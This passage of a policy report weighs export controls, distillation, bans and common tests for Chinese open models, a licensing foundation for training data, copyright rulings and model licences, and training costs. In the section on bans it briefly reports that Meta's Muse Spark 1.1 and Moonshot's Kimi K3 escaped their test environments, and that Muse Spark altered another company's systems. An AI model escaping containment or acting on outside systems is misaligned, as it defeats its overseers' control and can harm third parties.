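Chips are easier to control because each one has to be manufactured and shipped. But a Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may be able to rent them in a third country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this, effective immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia,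 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require additional licensing, because buyers may pass the chips on. American authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

These controls affect the models that Chinese companies train next, but not the ones people have already downloaded. How much they help is hard to tell. Chinese open models are close behind American closed ones despite years of restrictions. This might mean that the restrictions hardly work, or that there would be no gap without them. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind. But Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times say American restrictions will not stop China's progress (Zhang,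 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

### How distillation helps developers catch up

A developer can narrow the gap without importing more chips by using distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This is much like the hospital's fine-tuning, except that a model writes the examples instead of a clerk. The developer might send a million programming problems to a closed model's paid service, run the answers to see which ones work, and train the student on those.

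A student model can learn more from each example if the developer can see the teacher model's probabilities for the next word, such as 90% for "Canberra" and 6% for "Sydney". Training then adjusts the student's probabilities, *q*, to minimize −Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for each possible word *w*. The sum is smallest when the two models' probabilities match. Closed services often return only the words the teacher generated, so the developer has to collect more answers to teach the student the same thing.

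The answers can be cheap. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000. The developer still needs a good base model and the chips to train it. Distillation mainly saves the work of discovering good answers, which may otherwise require human experts or a lot of trial and error by the student model.

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, stopping it would lengthen their lag and give defenders more time to prepare for each new ability. The Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But how much stopping distillation would slow these developers is unknown. Moonshot denies the accusation about Kimi K3, and outsiders have no version of the model trained without distillation to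 compare it with. A crackdown would also rely on providers of closed models to spot the accounts involved, which can be hard when those accounts send the same programming questions as ordinary customers.

### Whether a ban at home would stop criminals

The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, writes that "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes". He expects an American ban to stop law-abiding companies and researchers while criminals abroad still download the model.

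How much an American ban would reduce attacks depends on where the attackers live. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 criminals use a Chinese model to attack American organisations, and that 150 of them live in the United States. If the ban persuades half of those 150 to give up, the number of attackers falls by 7.5%, but every lawful American user loses the model, including defenders. Hugging Face, for example, might not have had the Chinese model it used to analyse the attack on its systems.

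MacCarthy agrees that banning open models as a class would be "a terrible idea". He wants the government to test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), he had already called for treating Chinese models the same way. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less thoroughly just because it will be open. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

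Evaluators can test an open model with its safeguards already removed, as Tse and colleagues recommend, and judge the release on that result. This answers the objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That reply is weak because the maker of a closed model may notice the attempt and close the user's account.

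MacCarthy answers the objection that a ban is unenforceable by saying that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them. He argues that attackers would need a hub such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This overstates the government's power, because people can share weights directly and rent computers in other countries. But a ban would make a very large model less convenient to use, and some unskilled attackers would probably give up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also says that companies that provide access to models are often the best placed to act.

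Timing matters more than any of these points. If Meta had to pass a test before publishing Muse Spark 1.2, a failure could keep the weights off the internet. But an American test of a Chinese model may come after the weights are public, when it can only restrict their use in the United States. MacCarthy's proposal is therefore a good rule for American developers but a much weaker defence against foreign models. He accepts this, and says the real enforcement problem is the companies, customers and data centres outside American jurisdiction.

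An American testing law could also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects software source code. Weights differ from source code because no person writes or reads them, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they count as speech. He still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Sensible protections would include clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court.

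### Whether China would agree to common tests

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has studied the problem as proliferation, the spread of dangerous technology to more people. In November 2026 it published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which finds that there is a growing risk of open-source AI spreading among malicious groups outside governments and that policy has not kept pace. This followed a project, announced in *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), to study how such groups could get AI and whether export controls and arms agreements could stop them. The project looked separately at autonomous weapons, such as converted commercial drones, and at open-source language models, because they spread in different ways.

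Older agreements, such as those on nuclear material, are a poor template for language models. Inspectors can count nuclear material, and a group that wants some has to take it from somebody. Copying a language model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. An agreement on language models would therefore have to apply before publication, when a few companies still hold the only copies.

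Because few companies develop open models near the current frontier, China and the United States could cover most of them by both requiring tests before release. These rules would apply to Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon. Cheating would also be easier to discover than under most arms agreements, because anybody can download and test a published model. By then it would be too late to recall the model, but the discovery could still affect whether the other country kept to the agreement.

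The two governments have made some encouraging agreements on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. MacCarthy says the two countries already work together against online scams and child abuse networks, and he thinks cooperation on AI could survive other quarrels if it stayed narrow and technical.

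But neither agreement limits what developers may publish. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over chips and export controls also remain (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

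Chinese researchers and companies have shown more interest in the specific problem. In March, a Tsinghua University centre published *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026), which considers how international cooperation could reduce the danger. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and helped write a framework for withholding dangerous models, and Moonshot removed some hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies acted voluntarily and still published their weights. Their actions suggest that Chinese developers might accept common tests for the worst dangers, especially biological weapons, which threaten China as much as anyone. A limit on hacking skill would be harder to agree on because it would exclude more models and cost the companies more.

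China also gains from open release. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares China's approach to the way Huawei expanded in telecommunications. Chinese companies give the weights away and sell the technology that goes with them, which leaves customers dependent on the companies. MacCarthy thinks the United States could offer access to its market in return for passing safety tests. A condition that applied only to Chinese models would look like protectionism, so American open models would have to pass the same tests.

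### Whether a foundation would displace foreign models

A licensing foundation in the Netherlands or the United States would compete with Chinese models for lawful customers. A hospital might choose the foundation's model because its data is documented and the foundation provides support when the model fails. Governments could help by requiring such documentation for the software they buy. Users in other countries could also choose the foundation's model if its licences were available to them.

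Criminals would still have the Chinese models no matter how many hospitals switched to the foundation's, so at first the foundation would only add to the models available. It would add little danger if only licensees had its weights, but it would not reduce the danger from models already released.

The foundation might reduce the foreign supply indirectly. Moonshot charges large businesses that sell access to Kimi K3, and if enough of them moved to the foundation's model, Moonshot would earn less from publishing its weights. It might then publish fewer models, but it might also cut its prices, loosen its licence or ask the Chinese government for support. If Sharma is right about China's aims, the government would have a reason to provide that support. The foundation would have a better chance of displacing foreign open models if China had already agreed to hold back the most dangerous ones,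 because lawful users would then need somewhere else to get those abilities.

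## What licences on data and models can and cannot do

A licensing foundation would need one set of licences for the texts it gets from their owners and another for the data and models it supplies to developers. It can't sell developers rights that the owners haven't given it.

### Four kinds of training text

**Public-domain text** has no copyright, usually because the copyright has expired. A foundation can train on it, copy it and sell it. Most of it is old. In the United States, for example, books published before 1931 are free to use, but they contain nothing about modern medicine or software. Many court judgments, however, are both recent and free of copyright.

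Openly licensed text still has an owner, who has given everyone permission in advance to use it on certain conditions. Wikipedia's licence requires people who pass on its text to credit the authors and to license adapted versions on the same terms. Lawyers disagree about whether a model trained on Wikipedia is an adapted version. A foundation can choose simpler terms for its own datasets. LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, recommends licences such as CC BY 4.0, which mainly requires users to give credit.

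When text is paid for, the contract should specify whether the foundation may use it for one model or for all later ones, whether it may publish the weights, and whether it may pass on the text itself.

**Scraped text** is text that someone has used a program to copy from websites without asking permission. It makes up much of the training data for most large models, and its use has led to many lawsuits.

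### Training on copyrighted work in the United States

American law has no special rule for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models. William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books and to buy and scan printed copies, but not to build a library from pirated ones. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, and *Training on Trial* (2026) notes that he did not treat the unlawful source of Meta's books as decisive.

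The judges also disagreed about harm to the market. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, Alsup rejected the idea that competition from new, non-infringing AI text counts as harm. Chhabria accepted it, but the authors suing Meta had not shown any such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor, writes that in Chhabria's view training is usually not fair use, and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering".

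Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). These payments compensate for past copying from pirate sites, so they are a poor guide to what a training licence should cost.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for lawyers and sold it as an alternative to Westlaw, a legal database. To train the search engine, ROSS used about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers that its contractors had written. The contractors took many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre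 GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that this was not fair use because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's system only found passages in existing judgments and wrote nothing new, so the ruling may not apply to chatbots. But the ruling should worry a foundation that wants to train a model on a legal publisher's summaries without permission and license it to companies that sell legal research.

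The largest pending case combines lawsuits against OpenAI by *The New York Times*, authors and others. The final written arguments on fair use were due on 6 November (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). The technology industry argues that training is fair use (CCIA, *AI and Copyrights*, 2026). The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that "robust licensing markets" for training data already exist.

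A large foundation would strengthen copyright owners' argument that lost licence fees count as harm. In 1994 the appeals court that covers New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the publishers' lost fees as harm, partly because companies already had a practical way to buy permission. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost fees for AI training. But if hundreds of publishers sold training rights through a foundation, owners could more easily argue that a developer who scraped their work had avoided paying for a licence it could have bought.

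### Training on copyrighted work in the European Union

A 2019 European directive covers much AI training. It allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations, but a foundation that sells models to companies might not qualify for it.

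In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his opinion in the court's first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar concluded that the mining exception generally covers training language models (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

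Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, explains the limits he set. Developers may not take text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get round technical barriers. They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. A website can opt out in its robots.txt file, which lists the pages automated programs may visit. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use might count if current programs can reliably interpret it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. If many sites adopt it, developers will have less free text to use in Europe, and a foundation's permissions will become more valuable.

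The opinion doesn't bind the court, which has yet to rule. The judgment may not deal with training, because Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical. He also described some of his own views on those questions as provisional.

### Data a foundation can use but not pass on

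Copyright law treats copying a text and supplying it to other people as separate acts. The European text and data mining exception covers copies made for analysis, but it doesn't let anyone distribute them. American courts judge each use separately, which is why Judge Alsup could find that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not. A foundation might lawfully train a model on a million web pages without the right to sell those pages as a dataset. A contract with a newspaper can also allow training but not resale.

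So the foundation could license models trained on a wide range of text, but it could license a much smaller range of datasets. The datasets it sold could include only public-domain text, text under suitable open licences, and text whose owners had agreed to resale.

The foundation could partly avoid this problem by publishing a list of web addresses instead of the text. The German non-profit LAION did this for image generators, publishing links to pictures along with their captions. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a Hamburg appeal court found that LAION's work fell within the mining exception. But web pages change or disappear, and each customer needs its own legal right to copy the linked pages. Alternatively, customers could train their models on the foundation's computers, so that the text never leaves those computers.

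Publishing weights could also count as passing on data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because the models could reproduce them. A week earlier, a British judge had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the pictures it was trained on. If the Munich court is right, a foundation that gives away a model might also be distributing every text the model has memorised. The foundation could reduce this risk by removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated text most easily, and by getting copyright owners' written permission to distribute the weights.

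### Terms on models

The terms on existing models range from almost none to a ban on all commercial use without a separate agreement.

| Licence | Example | Who may use it commercially | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Anyone | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changed files |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | NVIDIA's Nemotron | Anyone | Keep the licence and notices; certain patent or copyright lawsuits end the licence |
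| BigScience RAIL | BLOOM | Anyone, except for listed uses | Pass the same bans on to customers, and tell readers that a machine wrote the text |
| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | Companies with up to 700 million monthly users; larger ones must ask Meta | Obey Meta's list of banned uses, display "Built with Llama", and start an altered model's name with "Llama" |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Most businesses; large sellers of access to models need a separate agreement | Very large products must display the model's name |
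| Mistral Research License | Mistral Large 2 | Nobody without a separate commercial licence | Use and share the model only for research and other non-commercial purposes |

Apache 2.0 was written for software, and lawyers can't be sure how all its terms apply to model weights. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW specifically for models and released version 1.1 in May 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Linux Foundation Submits OpenMDW for Open-Source Review*. *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) explains that one OpenMDW file can cover a model's weights, code, data and documentation. The licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, so users don't have to work out which of these applies. They don't have to publish their changes, and they can use the model's outputs however they like, even to train a rival model. The Linux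 Foundation reports that NVIDIA has adopted OpenMDW for several families of models.

BLOOM's licence allows commercial use but bans some uses, including medical advice and harmful disinformation. It also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. This term, which permissive licences lack, would help a developer who needed to replace a faulty model.

Llama's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. This protects Meta from its largest competitors but does little for safety, since only a handful of companies are that large. Meta counts users only once, for the month before the model's release, so a start-up that passes the limit later doesn't need permission. A separate term bars individuals and companies based in the EU from using Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but they may use products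 that others build with these models.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be able to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

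The developer must describe all of the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where others can download or buy the rest, but it doesn't have to publish the data. Some supporters of free software objected that people can't fully study a model without its data. But requiring developers to publish the data would exclude models trained on medical records, or on news articles that the developer isn't allowed to share.

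A foundation could therefore train on newspaper articles it can't share and still meet the data requirement, but it would not meet the definition if it restricted how people used the model. BLOOM's bans, Llama's size limit and Mistral's ban on commercial use all break this rule, and so would a ban on making weapons. Supporters of the rule argue that the law should deal with crimes. They also point out that if every developer wrote its own list of banned uses, anyone who combined several models would have to obey all the lists.

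OpenMDW was written to avoid such restrictions. When the Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval in August 2026, Dolan affirmed in *For Approval* that the licence did not discriminate against any group or field of work. But an approved licence doesn't make a model open source. The lawyer Chestek (2026) observed in *For Approval* that a developer can release only the model under OpenMDW and leave out the data. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a May 2026 survey by the research firm RedMonk included 40 models that were not closed, none of which qualified as open-source AI.

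### Licences as a safety measure

A use-restricted licence works best on companies with money and a reputation to lose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company could save $200,000 by breaking the terms. If it had a 10% chance of being caught and would then lose $5 million in damages and customers, breaking the terms would cost it $500,000 on average, so complying would be better. A criminal who uses the same model for fraud already risks prison, so a licence clause forbidding fraud is unlikely to deter them.

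Licence terms can be weak in practice. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built from one of Meta's Llama models. Meta's policy banned military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it could not take back the weights.

Licences can reduce misuse by requiring hosting services to check for abuse, since these services have assets to lose if they don't comply. A breach of the licence would also give a model hub a clear reason to remove an altered model.

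**It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.** American copyright protects only works with a human author, and weights are set by a training program rather than a person. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices in selecting the data and designing the training. In Europe, a separate right protects investment in collecting existing data into a database, but weights look more like newly created data, which that right does not cover.

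Whether copyright covers model weights matters because copyright binds even people who never signed anything. In 2008 an American appeals court held that the author of free software for model railways could sue for copyright infringement after a company ignored the conditions of his licence. If weights have no copyright, the foundation would have to rely mainly on contracts, which usually bind only those who agreed to them, and someone who downloaded a leaked copy would have agreed to nothing. Damages for breach of contract also normally depend on what the licensor lost, which may be close to nothing when the model was free.

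A foundation that gives its weights only to approved customers could also use trade-secret law. If a customer leaked the weights, the foundation could sue that customer, and perhaps anyone who knowingly used the leaked copy. Trade-secret law does not protect weights that anyone can download, because they are no longer secret.

Even with a strong legal claim, the foundation would first have to notice the breach. Researchers caught one case in 2024 because two models shared an unusual ability. Llama3-V, released by a group that included Stanford students, could read characters from ancient Chinese bamboo strips. So could MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, whose Chinese developers had scanned and labelled the strips themselves and never published the data. The students apologised and withdrew their model.

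Those two models were easy to compare because both were public. If the suspected model were available only through a website, the foundation could look for a hidden mark and then ask a court to order the owner to hand over the weights for a test of descent. It would also have to prove which term the owner had broken. A missing notice is easy to prove, but use for a banned purpose may leave evidence only in the owner's private records. A lawsuit might cost more than the foundation could recover, especially against a small company abroad.

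### Licences as a source of income

A paid model has to compete with free ones of similar quality. Suppose a start-up could download a free model but would have to spend $40,000 checking the model's data and writing the documents its customers require. If the foundation's model comes with that work done, the start-up should pay up to $40,000 for it if it is as good as the free one, and less, perhaps nothing, if it is worse.

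Mistral's choices suggest that charging for weights is hard. The company required a separate licence for commercial use of Mistral Large 2 in 2024, but released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. A foundation could instead give away the weights and charge for support, regular updates and insurance against copyright claims.

The closest precedent is Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid data service run by the non-profit behind Wikipedia. Wikipedia's text is free to use, so customers pay for a reliable supply of large amounts of organised, up-to-date text rather than for permission. Google became the first publicly known customer in 2022. In January 2026 the non-profit also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, according to Storyboard18's *Wikimedia signs AI partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft as it turns 25* (2026). Its smaller partners include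 the search engine Ecosia and Pleias, a French AI company.

The service earned $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, up from $3.4 million the year before, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024-2025*. It ended the year with 13 commercial customers, an average of roughly $640,000 each. Wikimedia Enterprise has since reported that it is profitable.

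This is encouraging for a foundation that wants to sell data, because it shows that large AI companies will pay for text they could copy for free. But the service brought in only 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's revenue, and the organisation still plans to rely on small donations. Volunteers also write Wikipedia without pay, whereas a licensing foundation would have to share its income with publishers. Wikipedia's customers have a reason to keep paying for the feed because the text changes every minute. A customer would need to download a finished model or an archive of old newspapers only once.

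### One start-up under three licences

Suppose the start-up that makes the research assistant for law firms fine-tunes the foundation's model on court judgments and earns $3 million a year from the product.

**Under a permissive licence such as OpenMDW**, the start-up doesn't have to pay or report to anyone. If it gives law firms copies of the model, it must include the licence and the original notices. It can keep its changes secret and sell the altered model on its own terms. The foundation may never learn that the product exists, so it may be unable to warn the start-up about a flaw. If a customer uses the assistant to write fraudulent demands for money, the victims can go to the police and the courts, but the customer has not broken the foundation's licence.

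**Under a use-restricted licence such as BLOOM's**, the start-up must write the list of banned uses into its contracts with law firms and make sure readers know a machine wrote the text. One of the banned uses is producing information for asylum processes. The licence's examples are about profiling people, but a cautious start-up might still turn away a firm that represents refugees. The ban could therefore stop an honest lawyer without stopping a customer who is willing to ignore it. The start-up would also have to decide how closely to check what its customers do, which is hard because lawyers must keep their clients' affairs confidential.

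**Under a paid licence from the foundation**, the start-up needs approval before it gets the weights. At a hypothetical 2% of revenue, it would owe $60,000 a year. It must install corrected versions and report misuse. It may not share the weights, even in altered form, with anyone the foundation hasn't approved. If a publisher withdraws its articles, the start-up may have to move to a new version of the model and repeat its fine-tuning.

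None of these licences would give the start-up rights that belong to other people. It would still need permission to train on Westlaw's headnotes. Under Szpunar's reasoning, the start-up could also infringe European publishers' rights if its assistant fetched news articles from the web and repeated their wording too closely.

The paid licence gives the foundation the most power, because the foundation can end it and require the start-up to delete both the original model and its altered version. But the start-up would keep its collection of court judgments and could use them to fine-tune a free model instead. If the free model were nearly as good, the start-up might need only a few weeks' work to replace what it had lost.

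## How good a foundation's models could be, and what they would cost

A licensing foundation can set terms only for developers who want its models, so its prospects depend on how much quality the models lose by being trained only on lawful data, and on whether the foundation can afford to train a competitive model.

### Training on openly licensed text

The datasets a foundation could sell would resemble the Common Pile, a collection of mostly English text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court judgments, computer code, Wikipedia and transcripts of YouTube videos. They left out sources whose licence labels they didn't trust, because people often repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant. They also left out text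 written by language models, because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

After the researchers removed duplicates, poor code and badly scanned pages, 1.8 terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens. To train a model on a trillion tokens, they used the better sources, such as scientific papers, six times, but only a quarter of the patents.

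They first compared datasets by training a small model of 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each, with everything else held equal. On average, the Common Pile model scored about three points higher than the model trained on the best earlier collection of openly licensed text, and about three points lower than the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages. It did as well as the FineWeb model on science and general knowledge but scored lower mostly on two tests of everyday common sense, probably because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies or sport.

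The researchers then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The table compares them with models of about the same size trained on unlicensed text. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, HellaSwag is a test of choosing the most plausible ending to an everyday scene, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
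|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, first model | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, second model | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

With the same amount of training, the Comma models did about as well as the others, which came out in 2023 and 2024. But Comma's developers could use better filters and training methods, so the three-point loss in the controlled experiment is a fairer estimate of what a developer gives up by using only open text.

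Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, performs far better than both Comma models. A developer would have to go through the filtered Common Pile about 78 times to train on as many tokens as Alibaba did. The second Comma model already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues cite research suggesting that so much repetition brings diminishing returns. So the main problem with openly licensed text is that there is too little of it, especially for larger training runs.

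The shortage may ease, since about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. A foundation could also add text it has paid for. Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-generated text because of legal doubt, but a foundation might be able to avoid that doubt by generating text with a model trained only on cleared data.

### Leaving out websites that object

A foundation that licenses only models, not datasets, could also train on web pages whose owners haven't opted out, if Szpunar's reading of European law is right.

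Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. They took a collection of educational web pages and removed every site that was blocking AI companies' crawlers in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They trained two models of 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and the other from the reduced one.

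The model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8% on ten general tests, and the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5%. Without one of those tests, the full-collection model would be ahead by 0.3 points. Neither difference is large enough to matter to a customer.

Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, even on questions about recent events and politics. The researchers think other sites supply the same facts, and they found that some sites republish the publishers' articles. The share of documents with a long passage matching *The New York Times* fell only from 0.35% to 0.27% when they applied the opt-outs. A foundation that respects every opt-out may therefore still train on text whose owner objected.

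The losses were in narrower areas. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and easier to mislead with altered facts. Fan and colleagues also tried adding blocked sites back near the end of training, and the medical ones helped noticeably. This suggests that a foundation with little money should buy medical text before news, at least in English. But good text is scarcer in Dutch, which is why news articles were so valuable to GPT-NL.

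These results come from small models and from opt-outs as they stood nearly two years ago. If many more sites have opted out since, the loss could be larger now.

### Why fully open models trail

Apertus, the Swiss model, shows how far a public project can get with documented data. Its developers trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, write that fully open models "still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". In their own tests, the smaller model followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. But Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the larger model remains well behind open-weight models of similar size, especially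 in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

Ibrahim also quotes Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, who estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy is a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, so it has little reason to exaggerate Apertus's weaknesses.

Differences in data, computing power, later training and staff could explain the gap. Nobody has varied all four in one experiment, so their exact shares are unknown, but there is some evidence on each.

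**Data** probably explains a small part of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that giving up some data affects a model's performance. Artificialy's head of deep learning thinks the result can be a "slight quality gap". Both views fit the experiments by Kandpal and Fan, in which models trained on cleaner data scored at most a few points lower.

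**Computing power** probably explains more. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so the first version of the larger Apertus model took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ weights) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Some leading models take more than ten times as many.

**Later training** can improve a model a lot without more text from publishers. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on tasks and feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times and the training program makes the successful approaches more likely. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text before this stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after it. Apertus 1.5 has also gained from later training.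 Its new option to reason at length before answering raised the smaller model's scores in mathematics by up to 20 points. Programming and mathematics suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers, and they are among the subjects in which Apertus is furthest behind.

**Staff** are the hardest to assess. Xu and colleagues list a core team of 23, mostly from two Swiss universities, with help from many other contributors. No study shows how much better Apertus would be with a larger or more experienced team. But skilled researchers find ways to train better models with the same number of chips, so a foundation with too few of them would also get less out of its computing budget.

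### The cost of one training run

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a figure that helps in estimating the cost. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that this includes later training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the largest models, such as Claude Fable 5, may have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". A run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore produce a very strong model, but perhaps not one that matches the best.

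Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

The estimated cost is sensitive to the assumed rental price and chip speed. At $3 an hour, the run would cost $208 million. The Apertus team's chips each processed about 5,400 tokens a second, presumably when training the smaller model. That is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 5,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed and $2 an hour, the run would cost about $214 million. Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent.

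The foundation would also need enough chips running at once. Apertus was trained on more than 4,000 chips for several months, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences. At the speed assumed in the first calculation, 4,000 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and by then the model would be out of date. With 25,000 chips, it would take about four months.

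A foundation might also need more operations than Anthropic to get an equally good model. Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid progress in training methods, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Nesov guesses that improvements available in 2026 are worth about three times as much computing power. On that estimate, a foundation without those improvements would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about $417 million at the original price and speed.

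The budget has to cover more than the final run, because developers first test their methods on smaller models and some large runs fail. The table gives two invented budgets for a two-year project, both based on Anthropic's level of efficiency and the original price and speed.

| Item | Frugal budget | Generous budget |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $139 million | $139 million |
| Experiments and failed runs | $69 million (half the cost of the final run) | $278 million (twice the cost of the final run) |
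| Staff, at $300,000 a year each | $60 million (100 people) | $150 million (250 people) |
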